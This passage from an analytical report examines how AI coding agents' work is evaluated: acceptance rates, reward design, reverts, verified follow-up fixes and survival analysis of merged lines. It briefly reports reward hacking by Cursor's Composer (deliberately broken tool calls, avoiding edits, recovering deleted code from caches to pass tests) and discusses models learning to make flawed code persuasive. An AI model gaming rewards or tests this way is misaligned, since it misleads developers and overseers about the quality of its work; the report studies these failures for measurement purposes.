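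Cursor released a model trained this way in September 2025. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The acceptance rate seems to have risen mostly because the model withheld suggestions that users would have rejected. That helps users concentrate, but it isn't evidence that the model's code became better or more persuasive.

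GitHub's results for a similar product look much the same. Its *next edit suggestions* feature proposes changes near where a developer is working, and GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) reports results for three releases. The last column multiplies the first two changes, assuming that both are relative to the previous version and that the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

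| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub used a large reasoning model as the grader for these models, rather than using acceptance as the reward. The grader also gave higher scores to edits that are easy to read on screen. Such edits probably help developers notice faults, unlike the tangled programs in the APPS experiment. But GitHub still used acceptance in live trials to decide what to release. Before November, the company tested nearly 30 candidates and found none good enough to replace the May model. Choosing among many candidates by acceptance also favors whatever raises it, even if no model is trained on acceptance.

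Training a model to maximize acceptance can distort its behavior, and so can a revised target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub began to also measure how many accepted characters stayed in the code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning instead produced long completions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

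### Longer edits and missing penalties

Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer, Cursor's agent model, on live users. After Composer was trained on users' responses, its edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users for reasons unrelated to the code.

The training produced two kinds of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer intended. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could not lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making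 risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It made far fewer edits until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

In both cases, the model improved its score by avoiding judgment. Neither case involved flawed code that fooled a user, so the two cases support the premise that training exploits gaps in the reward more than they support the whole persuasion argument.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to sustain, because people trying to finish their work put up with fewer faults than a benchmark lets through. That is persuasive for these two faults, since an agent that kept breaking its tools or asking questions would soon annoy users. But most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. The library's late-fee fault took eight months to appear, and by then a reward given within the hour would have reinforced the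 change that caused it. Cursor runs its own evaluations on each new version before release, which could catch a general decline but not every such fault.

### Training towards merged patches

Other training methods use the merged code itself as the target. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) collected public GitHub activity from 2015 to August 2024 and kept only merged pull requests, about 11 million after filtering. From these they selected bug fixes linked to a written issue. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model received the issue and the relevant files and proposed its own patch.

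The reward was −1 if the output had the wrong format. Otherwise it was a score between 0 and 1 for how similar the text of the model's patch was to the patch the project had merged. This score takes little compute because it doesn't require building or running the software, but a correct patch written differently from the merged one scores poorly. If the library's May change were in the data, a copy of it would score 1 despite its New Year fault, while a correct version built around the project's date function would score much lower.

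No reviewer judges the model's output in this method, so training cannot reward the model for persuading one. The model does inherit the mistakes of past reviewers, but it still solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified after training, substantially more than the original Llama model, although it generated 500 patches per problem and used tests to choose among them. Hidden tests decided the score, so similarity to merged code must have carried a good deal of information about correctness.

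GitHub first trained its model for next edit suggestions on merged code from its internal pull requests, and the result was worse than an ordinary language model with no such training. The trained model tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. Pull requests show the finished change but not the order of the edits that led to it, and they contain almost no examples of when to leave code alone. GitHub got better results by training on recordings of volunteers at work.

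OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to make codex-1, an early model behind Codex, write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences" and run tests until they pass, according to its *Addendum to OpenAI o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). This training may not explain Codex's high merge rates in 2025. Codex no longer led Claude Code after Mazloomzadeh and colleagues adjusted for differences between projects, and its remaining success could come from better code, a more agreeable style, or both.

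### When correct code is the easier route

The main reply to the persuasion argument is that correct code is often the easiest code to get approved. Almost any reviewer will object to a program that crashes on its first run, and a model can learn to write code that doesn't crash more easily than it can learn to make a crash look acceptable. The SWE-bench maintainers accepted hardly any patches that failed the hidden tests. For faults this visible, a − b is large, and training on approval should mostly improve the code. The results from *SWE-RL* and from the corrected story experiment fit this reply.

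Training on approval works less well for faults that reviewers seldom notice. If b is already 0.8 for a missing security check, adding the check raises acceptance by only 0.1, so training does little to teach the model to add it, even if the model has no tendency to persuade reviewers. The model will probably improve only on the faults that reviewers tend to notice. This is less alarming than learned deception, but it still makes a high acceptance rate misleading.

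Developers can also combine approval with tests. Suppose that, after the library agent's training, a change must also pass an independent set of tests to earn a reward. The tests pass 95% of correct changes and 30% of flawed ones, and their mistakes are unrelated to the maintainer's. The maintainer accepted 54 correct changes and 20 flawed ones. About 51 of the correct changes and 6 of the flawed ones pass the tests, which raises precision from 73% to about 90%. If the model then learns to exploit the tests and 60% of flawed changes pass, precision falls to about 81%.

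Models do exploit test-based rewards. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a codebase and the model had to rebuild it so that the tests passed. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library. Cursor found these workarounds by having agents monitor the training.

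Adding a reward for code quality can create problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of training methods, cites work in which a model rewarded only for quality produced empty code or comments. Requiring correctness as well does not fully solve this, because a program written around particular test cases can pass them and still be impossible to maintain. The review also notes that some methods are evaluated with the same tool that supplied the reward. The same problem arises when a company trains a model on acceptance and then announces a higher acceptance rate.

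Assisted review could lower b, but it could also reject more correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found that language models rejected 5.9% of correct programs when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, compared with 3.7% when they only answered yes or no. That increase may be acceptable if the review also rejects enough flawed code. But an AI reviewer whose verdict becomes part of the reward is also a grader, and the findings of Højmark and colleagues give reason to expect a model trained on that reward to learn the reviewer's preferences.

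### Evidence that could settle it

A rising acceptance rate doesn't show which of these accounts is correct. In *Habituation at the Gate*, approval rose by 14.5 points as reviewers gained experience with agents, almost exactly the increase that Wen and colleagues produced by training. But *Habituation at the Gate* doesn't link its increase to models trained on approval. Reviewers may have become less strict, or learned to give agents suitable work.

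A better experiment would take one model before and after training on real acceptance decisions and give both versions the same tasks. Maintainers would judge the results in random order without knowing which version wrote them. Separate experts would then decide which changes were correct, using tests and new inputs that had played no part in the training. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

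| Explanation | Share of correct changes | Approval of flawed changes | Approval of the old version's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code improves | Rises | Steady, or higher if only subtle faults remain | Steady |
| Flawed code becomes more convincing | Steady | Rises | Steady |
| The model withholds doubtful work | Rises, but with fewer changes submitted | Uncertain | Steady |
| Reviewers relax | Steady | Rises | Rises |

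To see the last pattern, the researchers would need to show reviewers the old version's code again at a later date.

The false approval rate, b, could mislead them on its own. Suppose the maintainer accepts 10% of changes with obvious faults and 50% of changes with subtle ones, and the library agent's 40 flawed changes are split evenly between the two. Then b is 0.3. If training removes every obvious fault but no subtle ones, b rises to 0.5, as in the persuasion example. Here, it rises only because the remaining flawed changes are the subtle ones, which are no more convincing than before. Meanwhile, q has risen to 0.8, and label precision has improved from 82% to 88%.

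Wen and colleagues removed part of this problem by comparing tasks that both versions get wrong. The experts could also measure how wrong each program is. If the trained version's failures pass fewer independent tests than the old version's but get more approval, as in the pair with 26.8% and 58.3%, persuasion is the better explanation. That pattern would have to hold across the whole sample, not just in one pair.

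Researchers would need about 93 flawed changes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in b from 0.3 to 0.5. If 60% of changes are correct, that means collecting roughly 230 changes from each version. Detecting a rise from 0.30 to 0.35 would take nearly 1,400 flawed changes per version. Companies that train on acceptance have the models and the users to run either study. The experts could still miss faults like the one at New Year, which may only be discovered when someone has to repair the merged code.

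## Reverts and follow-up fixes after the merge

The library's maintainer learned that the May change was flawed when a volunteer repaired it in January. A researcher who has only the project's history must infer that the January repair fixed the May change. Studies use different methods to link repairs to earlier changes. They report revert rates for agents' work from 0.2% to 14.5%, and they disagree on whether agents' code or people's code needs more repair.

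### Linking a repair to the change it repairs

Most methods start by collecting later changes to the same files. Suppose three later changes touch the library's fee calculation: one in July that shows fees in euros, one in October that repairs an old rounding error, and the January fix. All three are candidates. This step misses repairs in other files, even if the May change made them necessary. It would have missed the January fix if the volunteer had corrected the fee in the code that prints the bill.

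The next step is to filter the candidates by type or message. Keeping only changes labeled as fixes removes the July change, but it would also remove the January fix if the volunteer had titled it "Simplify fee calculation" or included it in a pull request for a new feature.

Searches for reverts can be more exact because Git's revert command writes a standard message naming the commit it undoes. *Why are Commits being Reverted?* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) searches for that message. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) looks for a later pull request with "revert" in its title that refers to the original by title or number. Both rules identify what the developer undid, but they miss reverts in which someone restores the old code by hand and describes the change differently. *Characterizing and Identifying Reverted Commits* therefore compares the changed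 content as well as the messages.

Someone then has to verify that the later change repairs the earlier one. This check excludes the October fix, because the rounding error already existed before May. A common automatic shortcut, called SZZ after its inventors, takes the lines that a fix modified and attributes the bug to the last commit that had touched them. If a developer had renamed a variable on those lines in September, SZZ would attribute the bug to the renaming instead of the May change. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which only about half of the commits that SZZ identified had introduced the bug.

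Finally, the researcher sets a time window. Windows of 30 and 90 days are common, but both would miss the January fix, which came eight months after the merge. A longer window includes more repairs, but it also includes more unrelated edits and restricts the study to older changes, which were written by older agents.

### Reverts of sound code and repairs without a revert

Shimagaki and colleagues found that developers had reverted between 1% and 5% of commits in two Sony Mobile projects, two versions of Android and two smaller open-source tools. They sorted the reverts into 13 reasons, several of which don't imply a fault in the code:

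- **Release timing.** An Android developer planned to revert a change after copying it to an internal version of the code.
- **A dependency.** Gerrit, a code review tool, removed a change that was incompatible with the version of a library it was about to adopt.
- **A temporary workaround.** Sony Mobile often worked around a supplier's bug and reverted the workaround when the official fix arrived. Such a revert can mean that the workaround did its job.

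In the two Sony Mobile projects, 80% and 86% of the reverts that the researchers could classify had causes outside the team, such as a supplier's update or a dropped feature. In Android, 71% to 72% of the classified reverts had internal causes, mostly compilation errors and bugs.

A high revert rate may also reflect a project's customs. In the compiler project LLVM, a patch can be reverted if its author ignores comments made after the merge, according to LLVM's *Document our norms around reverts* (2021). In 2016, developers on LLVM's mailing list also discussed reverting a patch whenever someone asked for more design review. According to Philip's *Documenting community norms around reverts*, LLVM reverts more readily than some other projects and encourages developers to revert a problematic change before investigating it, then reapply a fixed version.

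Counting only reverts made soon after the merge excludes some of these benign cases. In one Sony Mobile project, the median time to a revert was 6 days when the change had introduced a bug, 43 days for a temporary workaround, and 82 days for a solution that had become obsolete. But a short window also misses bugs that took a long time to surface.

Developers often didn't record why they reverted a change. Shimagaki and colleagues could classify only 47% of the reverts. Nam and colleagues collected 6,257 reverted changes from 22 C and C++ projects and asked GPT-4o three times whether each revert concerned a defect. They kept a change only if all three answers were yes, which left 3,164. Most of the others were excluded because the developers hadn't explained the revert well enough, so many of those changes may have been defective too.

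Many repairs are not recorded as reverts. *On the Relationship between Refactoring Actions and Bugs* (2020) examined bug fixes in code that developers had earlier restructured. In 9% of the cases, the fix restored the earlier code, but none of these fixes was an explicit revert. One restored an older way of computing a value from a timestamp, with a comment that this was for backwards compatibility. More often, a developer repairs the code without restoring the old version, as in the library. Nam and colleagues counted about 430,000 reverts among 3.37 million fix-related commits in their projects, so a study of reverts alone would miss most repairs.

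### Verified fixes within 30 days

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, applied all four steps to 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones. The pull requests came from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars, and nearly all dated from the first seven months of 2025. They counted a later pull request as a candidate fix if the same project merged it within 30 days, AIDev classed it as a fix, and it changed at least one of the same files. They ignored overlap in files such as changelogs, which almost every pull request touches.

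Two annotators read 50 pairs of pull requests and decided whether the later one fixed the specific change the earlier one introduced. They agreed on 45. Claude Opus 4.8 then classified the other 4,716 pairs. One of the annotators checked 60 of the pairs the model had classified as fixes and found that 54 were correct.

Of the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix (a later fix to the same file), but 4.5% had one that was verified as a repair of that merge. Counting candidates without reading them could overstate the reversal rate fivefold.

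To compare agents with people, the researchers ended follow-up for both groups on 28 June 2025, when the human data stops. By then, 3.7% of agent merges (74 of 2,012) and 2.3% of human merges (95 of 4,063) had a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). In both groups, half of the verified fixes found within 30 days came in the first week. The study could not count repairs that took longer than 30 days, so this doesn't show that most faults surface quickly.

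The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to agent merges, people opened 27.4%, and other agents opened the rest. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to human merges. "The same agent" means the same product, and a person may well have found the fault and told the agent to repair it.

These comparisons may miss more repairs of human merges than of agent merges, a weakness the paper doesn't address. The method can find a fix only if the fixing pull request is in the dataset, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that AIDev contains only a sample of human pull requests. Humans mostly repair human work and agents mostly repair agent work, so the missing human pull requests would mainly be a problem for finding repairs of human merges.

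The effect could be large. As an invented example, suppose the dataset contains every agent pull request but only half of the human ones. Agents make 60% of the repairs to agent merges, and people make 90% of the repairs to human merges. The search would then find 80% of the repairs to agent merges but only 55% of those to human merges. The agents' fix rate would look about 1.45 times as high as the human rate even if the true rates were equal. The real coverage is unclear, so sampling may account for most of the 1.62 or hardly affect it. Missing human pull requests would also inflate the 69.6%.

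Takerngsaksiri and colleagues then checked whether four measures available at the time of the merge predicted a later fix: time under review, number of commits, amount of code changed after the first submission, and number of review items. Across all the projects, the merges that later needed a fix looked much like the others, with slightly shorter reviews and slightly fewer review items.

Within a project, by contrast, an agent merge with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix, and one with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds. Changes that took many attempts were probably harder to get right. But few pull requests differ that much, since the median was one commit for Codex and three for the other agents combined. A maintainer could use the number of commits to decide which merges to recheck, but not to identify the flawed ones.

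### Revert messages on the same file

Kraishan used a 90-day window and projects with more than 100 stars. For each merged pull request, the study retrieved later commits to the file that the pull request changed most, and flagged the pull request if any of those commits had a revert-style message. The table shows the results beside the verified fixes.

| Author | Verified fix within 30 days | Revert flagged within 90 days |
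|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Humans | 2.3% (shorter study period) | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people in how often their code was reverted. Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent wrote the code.

The detection rule is too loose to support that conclusion because it doesn't check what the revert undid. If five pull requests changed the library's fee file in spring and the maintainer reverted the last of them in June, the rule could flag all five. Files that change often are more likely to produce false matches. If 1% of commits are reverts, a file with 12 later commits has about an 11% chance of at least one revert, even if the original pull request had no defects.

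The high rates suggest that this happens often. The 11.5% for human pull requests is well above the 1% to 5% that Shimagaki and colleagues found with the exact Git message. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports revert rates of 0.9% to 1.6% for human commits in projects that use agents. A pull request can contain several commits, which may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

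The comparison with people also draws on different projects. The human pull requests come from 810 repositories, in which agents had opened a total of 9,750 pull requests. The revert rate for Codex covers 17,756 merged pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them came from other repositories. If developers in those repositories rarely write "revert" in a message, Codex will have a low revert rate regardless of the quality of its code.

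Kraishan also counted all later commits to the most-changed file in each pull request. Copilot's files had the fewest, while Codex's had slightly more than people's. Adjusted for size, Claude Code's pull requests needed the least follow-up, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, while the median human one changed 52. At those sizes, both rates work out to between two and three later commits, so most of Claude Code's apparent advantage comes from dividing by size.

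### Why Codex ranks first and last

Codex has the fewest flagged reverts but the highest rate of verified fixes. Both results could be accurate, because a developer can respond to the same fault by either reverting the change or fixing it. A developer who can get a fix from Codex in a few minutes has less reason to revert the whole change. Neither study tested this explanation.

The difference in methods may be enough on its own to explain the gap between the two studies' rates. Kraishan's study can count a revert of somebody else's change against a pull request, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues require a repair of the pull request's own change. The two studies also use different projects and time windows. Neither column is a sound ranking of the agents' code. The verified-fix rates for individual agents don't compare agents within the same projects either, and Cursor's rate rests on 153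 merges and Claude Code's on 63, two of which had a verified fix.

Studies of commits add to the disagreement. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For the open-source agent Aider, the rates were 0.17% and 0.90%. Commits by OpenHands, another open-source agent, were reverted more often than human commits (1.38% versus 1.03%).

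These studies also cover different work. The data that Khosravani and Mockus used contains only 843 commits identifiable as Codex's, while AIDev contains 814,522 Codex pull requests. Many projects combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can erase the agent's name. Some of the "human" commits are therefore likely to be unmarked agent work.

Results from tracing bug fixes back to earlier commits also favor agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used the SZZ algorithm and found that agents' pull requests consistently had a lower share of bug-inducing commits than people's. Khosravani and Mockus identified the last commit to touch a file before a person fixed a bug in it. That commit was Claude Code's a third as often as its share of the commits would predict.

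That second result leaves out every repair that an agent made. If agents open most of the fixes to their own merged code, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, that is most of the relevant evidence. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", "fail" and "resolve", which also appear in messages about other work, and SZZ adds further errors. These results give reason to doubt that agents' code needs much more repair than people's, but they don't show that it needs less.

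### Company data on reverts and incidents

Companies can connect a code change to builds, reviews and production failures, which public repositories rarely allow. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) report a study by Google, which develops its own coding models, of 3.52 million changes made between April 2025 and April 2026. Developers reverted AI-generated C++ changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones, but build failures and sanitizer findings were each about 1.3 times as common in the AI-generated changes. Sanitizers are tools that detect errors such as invalid memory access while a program runs.

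AI-generated changes also drew 1.92 times as many review comments that the author had to resolve before merging. Tran and colleagues infer that automated checks and reviewers catch the fatal errors in time. If so, the low revert rate reflects the checks and review as well as the quality of the code. These ratios are unadjusted, and the median AI-generated change was 89 lines, compared with 33 for human changes.

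Reverts also miss gradual damage. Over the year, compute use grew about 5% more in functions with mostly AI-generated code than in mostly human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8% more. A team may not notice differences of that size, and is unlikely to revert a working change because of them.

In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report much larger differences for a system that reviews low-risk changes automatically and can merge some of them without a human reviewer. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth of the rate of production incidents. But the system is designed to approve only changes that a model has scored as low-risk. It also merges changes from one major source of AI-written code only if that source has had no incidents and a low revert rate over the previous 60 days. The results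 suggest that Meta is good at picking safe changes, but they don't show that automatic review finds more faults than human review.

Vendors of tools for engineering teams report that incidents rise with AI use. Faros AI found a 242.7% increase in incidents per pull request in data covering 22,000 developers, according to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*. ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* reports that Cortex, another vendor, found an increase of about 23%.

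A tenfold gap between two vendors suggests that they count different things or have very different customers. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) relies on a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed as a team adopted AI, such as better incident reporting, would look like an effect of AI. A ratio of incidents to pull requests also doesn't show whether the AI-written changes caused the incidents.

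### One change and a group of changes

For a single change, a verified reversal is strong evidence of a flaw, as long as the verifier established why the developer made the reversal. It is weaker evidence that the reviewer missed something, because the reviewer may have known about the flaw before the merge. At the startup Manji studied, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that a known fault be fixed first. Both were merged from the lead's account without the fix, and the engineer later repaired one of them in a separate pull request.

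The lack of a reversal is much weaker evidence that a change is sound, since the library's May change had none until January.

The reversal rate for a group of changes depends on how many are flawed and how many of those flaws people find and traceably fix within the observation window. If 10% of one agent's merges are flawed and half of those flaws lead to a recorded reversal, its rate is 5%. An agent with 20% flawed merges has the same rate if only a quarter of its flaws lead to one. The second agent's flaws may be found less often because fewer people use the code it works on.

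A difference in revert or follow-up fix rates between two groups of merged changes is evidence about their code only if people were equally likely to discover and repair faults in both groups, and researchers were equally likely to find those repairs. Comparing merges from the same repositories and period helps with the first condition, though users may still use one group's code more than the other's. The second condition also requires records of who fixed what to be equally complete for both groups.

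## Churn and the survival of merged lines

Searching for repairs leaves out most of what happens to merged code. Researchers can instead follow every merged line and record when somebody first changes or deletes it, for any reason. They then don't have to match each repair to the change it fixed, but the result mixes repairs with new features, renamed variables and deleted files.

### GitClear's churn figures

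The public debate started with GitClear, a company that sells developer analytics. Its *Coding on Copilot* counts a line as churned if it reached the main branch and somebody revised or removed it within two weeks. Churned lines made up 3.3% of all changed lines in 2020, 3.6% in 2021, 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023, as Copilot spread to millions of developers. GitClear's best-known claim, that churn would double between 2021 and 2024, was a forecast. The company had a GPT-4 model fit a curve to the existing data and extend it to 2024, which gave 7.1%.

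Later GitClear figures in LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025) put churn at 3.3% in 2022 and 5.1% in 2025. The two sets of figures differ for 2022, so they don't form a single trend. Still, 5.1% is well below the forecast, even though many more developers were using AI by then.

None of these totals can be attributed to AI code, because GitClear grouped lines by year and not by whether a human or AI wrote them. The sample also grew from 497 repositories in 2020 to 1,294 in 2023, and the added repositories may rewrite their code more often. Even with a fixed sample, the totals would fit different explanations. If AI wrote a fifth of the lines in 2023 and churn in human code stayed at 4.0%, churn in AI code would have been about 12%. If instead every developer had started to merge earlier and tidy up afterwards, both rates could have been 5.5%.

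GitClear has since begun measuring AI use per developer, through connections to Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. According to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, heavy AI users produced nine times as much churn as non-users, but also four to ten times as much durable code. Their churn per durable line was therefore between 0.9 and 2.25 times that of non-users. GitClear adds that the jump in productivity partly reflects which developers use AI most.

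### Finding the same line again

To compare agents with people, researchers need to know who added each line and find that line again after other edits. Most use Git's blame command, which names the last commit to change each line of a file. Suppose a volunteer adds three lines at the top of a file, moving the library's fee calculation from line 40 to line 43. A tracker that looks only at line 40 finds different code there and records a modification that never happened. Following the line's identity avoids this error and also lets the tracker find the line in a renamed file.

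Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tracked about 276,000 lines both by line number and by identity. They counted 64.5% of the human-written lines as modified when tracking by line number and 29.0% when tracking by identity. The first author checked 300 lines by hand. Based on that check, an estimated 35.9% of the modifications recorded by line number were real, compared with 98.7% of those recorded by identity. The identity tracker missed about 7% of real modifications, often because the file contained another identical line.

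Some edits are trivial. Of the edits to a line's content, 18.8% changed only spacing. Researchers can count every edit or use a structural definition, which counts only edits that change the shape of the surrounding code, for example by adding a condition, and ignores new names, values and formatting. In the project lingo.dev, one commit restyled 128 lines by Devin so that an automatic check would pass. That is 128 modifications if every edit counts and 17 under the structural definition. But the structural definition would also ignore a repair that only corrected a number, such as the library's daily fee.

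### Survival curves and hazard ratios with ten lines

Suppose an agent adds ten lines to the library's software, six merged on 1 May and four on 22 September, and a researcher's data ends on 31 December. Somebody changes one line from each merge 30 days after that merge, and another of the May lines 200 days after the May merge. The other seven lines stay as they were.

The researcher can follow the September lines for only 100 days, so the three unmodified ones are right-censored. Counting them as permanent survivors gives a survival rate of 7 in 10, or 70%. Leaving them out gives 4 in 7, or 57%. The first figure assumes that nobody will ever change them, and the second throws away the 100 days in which nobody did. A Kaplan-Meier curve uses each line for as long as the researcher can observe it:

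S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every modification day tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of lines modified on that day and nᵢ is the number still unmodified and under observation just before it.

| Days after merge | Lines under observation | Event | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | Two modified | 80% |
| 100 | 8 | Three censored | 80% |
| 200 | 5 | One modified | 80% × 4/5 = 64% |

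The estimate of 64% assumes that the censored September lines would have gone on to survive at the same rate as the May lines. This assumption could be wrong if, for example, the agent had improved over the summer.

A hazard is the chance that somebody modifies a line at a given moment, if nobody has already. On day 200, somebody modified one of five agent lines, a hazard of 20%. If somebody also modified one of ten human lines 200 days after their merge, the human hazard was 10%, and the ratio of agent to human hazard was 2. Cox regression, the usual method, combines such comparisons over the whole period into one hazard ratio. A ratio below 1 means agents' lines last longer than human lines, and one above 1 means people modify them sooner.

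A hazard ratio can make a difference in survival seem larger than it is. If the ratio is constant over time, the share of agent lines that survive equals the human share raised to the power of the ratio. A hazard ratio of 0.76 means that agent lines have a 24% lower hazard than human lines. If 75% of human lines survive, about 80% of agent lines do (0.75^0.76).

Treating each line as a separate observation can also make a result look more certain than it is. If one formatting commit changes ten lines, the researcher has observed one decision, not ten. Clustering the standard errors by repository accounts for this by allowing the outcomes of lines in the same repository to be correlated.

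### Similar turnover, more bug fixes

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines merged in 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026, and compared agents' lines with people's in the same repository. They found no clear difference overall (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). A larger share of agents' lines were unmodified (75.8%, compared with 65.6% of people's), but agents' lines were newer on average, so there had been less time to change them. These raw percentages also mix projects that change at very different speeds.

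The two groups did differ in why people changed the code. Xia and Miller classified each modifying commit by purpose and counted bug fixes, security fixes and reverts as corrective maintenance. They report two ratios for corrective maintenance, both correct. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab cite the ratio of 1.49 (interval 1.05 to 2.12), which comes from a Cox model. In that model, a line drops out of the comparison once somebody changes it for another reason, such as adding a feature. The other ratio, 1.46 (1.02 to 2.08), comes from a Fine-Gray model, which keeps those lines in the denominator and so reflects the share of all merged lines that eventually get a fix.

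The gap is small in absolute terms. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Not all of those lines were faulty, since a commit that fixes a bug often changes harmless lines around it. Agents' pull requests also had a higher rate of verified follow-up fixes, though the data may miss more repairs to human code than to agents' code.

Xia and Miller also estimated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and tested six project characteristics that might explain the differences. Only the share of pull requests merged without review was significantly associated with the ratio. Under their model, the ratio is 1.75 times as high in a project that reviews nothing as in an otherwise similar one that reviews everything. Each ten-percentage-point rise in the unreviewed share corresponds to a ratio about 6% higher (1.75^0.1 ≈ 1.06).

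This result matters because unreviewed merges are so common, but it is fragile. The interval for the 6% runs from about 0.1% to 12%. Xia and Miller picked the six characteristics after exploring their data, and together these characteristics explain only 6% of the variation between projects. The analysis also counts every kind of modification as "maintenance burden", so projects that skip review may have more faults to repair, or they may just rewrite agents' code more freely.

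In Xia and Miller's month-by-month analysis, when agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a fix were about 8% higher. The increase was similar for commits by people alone, so agents repairing their own work don't account for all of it. The model adjusts for each project's usual rate of fixes and its number of commits, but they don't mention adjusting for changes over time that affected all projects.

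### The revised result of *Will It Survive?*

Rahman and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested the idea that agents' code is "disposable", merged quickly and soon replaced. The paper's current version follows 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev repositories until the end of 2025. Within the same repository, agents' lines had a hazard ratio of 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) relative to people's, so they lasted longer. The difference came from agents that a developer directs and supervises, mostly Copilot and Codex, with a ratio of 0.76. For Devin, which takes on whole tasks, the ratio was 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11).

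Papers from before the revision, including Xia and Miller's, cite an earlier version that covered 201 repositories and counted 53.9% of agents' lines and 69.3% of people's as modified. The current figures are 28.0% and 34.5%. The earlier version checked for each line at its original line number, which probably explains much of the drop.

The hazard ratio of 0.83 depends on giving every pull request the same weight. Imagine one pull request with 900 lines, of which developers later modify 1%, and nine with ten lines each, of which they modify half. If every line counts equally, developers modified 5.5% of the code, but if every pull request counts equally, they modified an average of 45% of each one. When Rahman and Shihab counted every line equally, the hazard ratio was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), which is compatible with no difference.

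They also measured changes within GitClear's two-week window separately for agents' and people's lines. Developers modified 8.3% of the supervised agents' lines in that time, 9.6% of people's and 12.0% of Devin's. The overall hazard ratio for agents was 1.01 in the first two weeks and fell to 0.65 after 90 days, so developers were not throwing away agents' code early. Part of the later advantage may come from timing, because projects merged most of the supervised agents' work later in the year than the human work. Among lines merged in the same repository and month, the ratio for supervised agents was 0.96, though few months had enough agent and human lines for a precise comparison.

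### Eighty-eight comparisons of the same code

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab went back to these lines in November 2026 to find out how much the answer depends on the researcher. They identified nine choices that every such study has to make, each with several defensible options. The table shows how much each choice can change a result. "Supervised" means Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code together.

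| Choice | Options compared | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Line tracking | By line number or by identity | Devin's hazard ratio: 0.99 or 1.29 |
| Files | With or without third-party and generated code | Supervised hazard ratio: 0.38 or 0.89 |
| Unit | Line, pull request or block of lines | Devin's hazard ratio: 0.90, 1.19 or 1.56 |
| Modification | Any edit or structural edits only | Supervised hazard ratio within repositories: 0.81 or 0.72 |
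| Purpose of the edit | Keywords or a language model | Corrective hazard ratio, all agents: 0.68 or 1.37 |
| Comparison | Across all repositories or within each one | Devin's hazard ratio: 0.90 or 1.06 |
| Uncertainty | Independent lines or clustered by repository | Devin's code modified sooner: 15 or 3 of 22 analyses |
| Follow-up | At least five months or at least eight | Devin's hazard ratio: 0.90 or 1.70 |
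| Who made the edit | Commit author only, or co-authors too | Human share of edits to agents' code: 87.7% or 83.7% |

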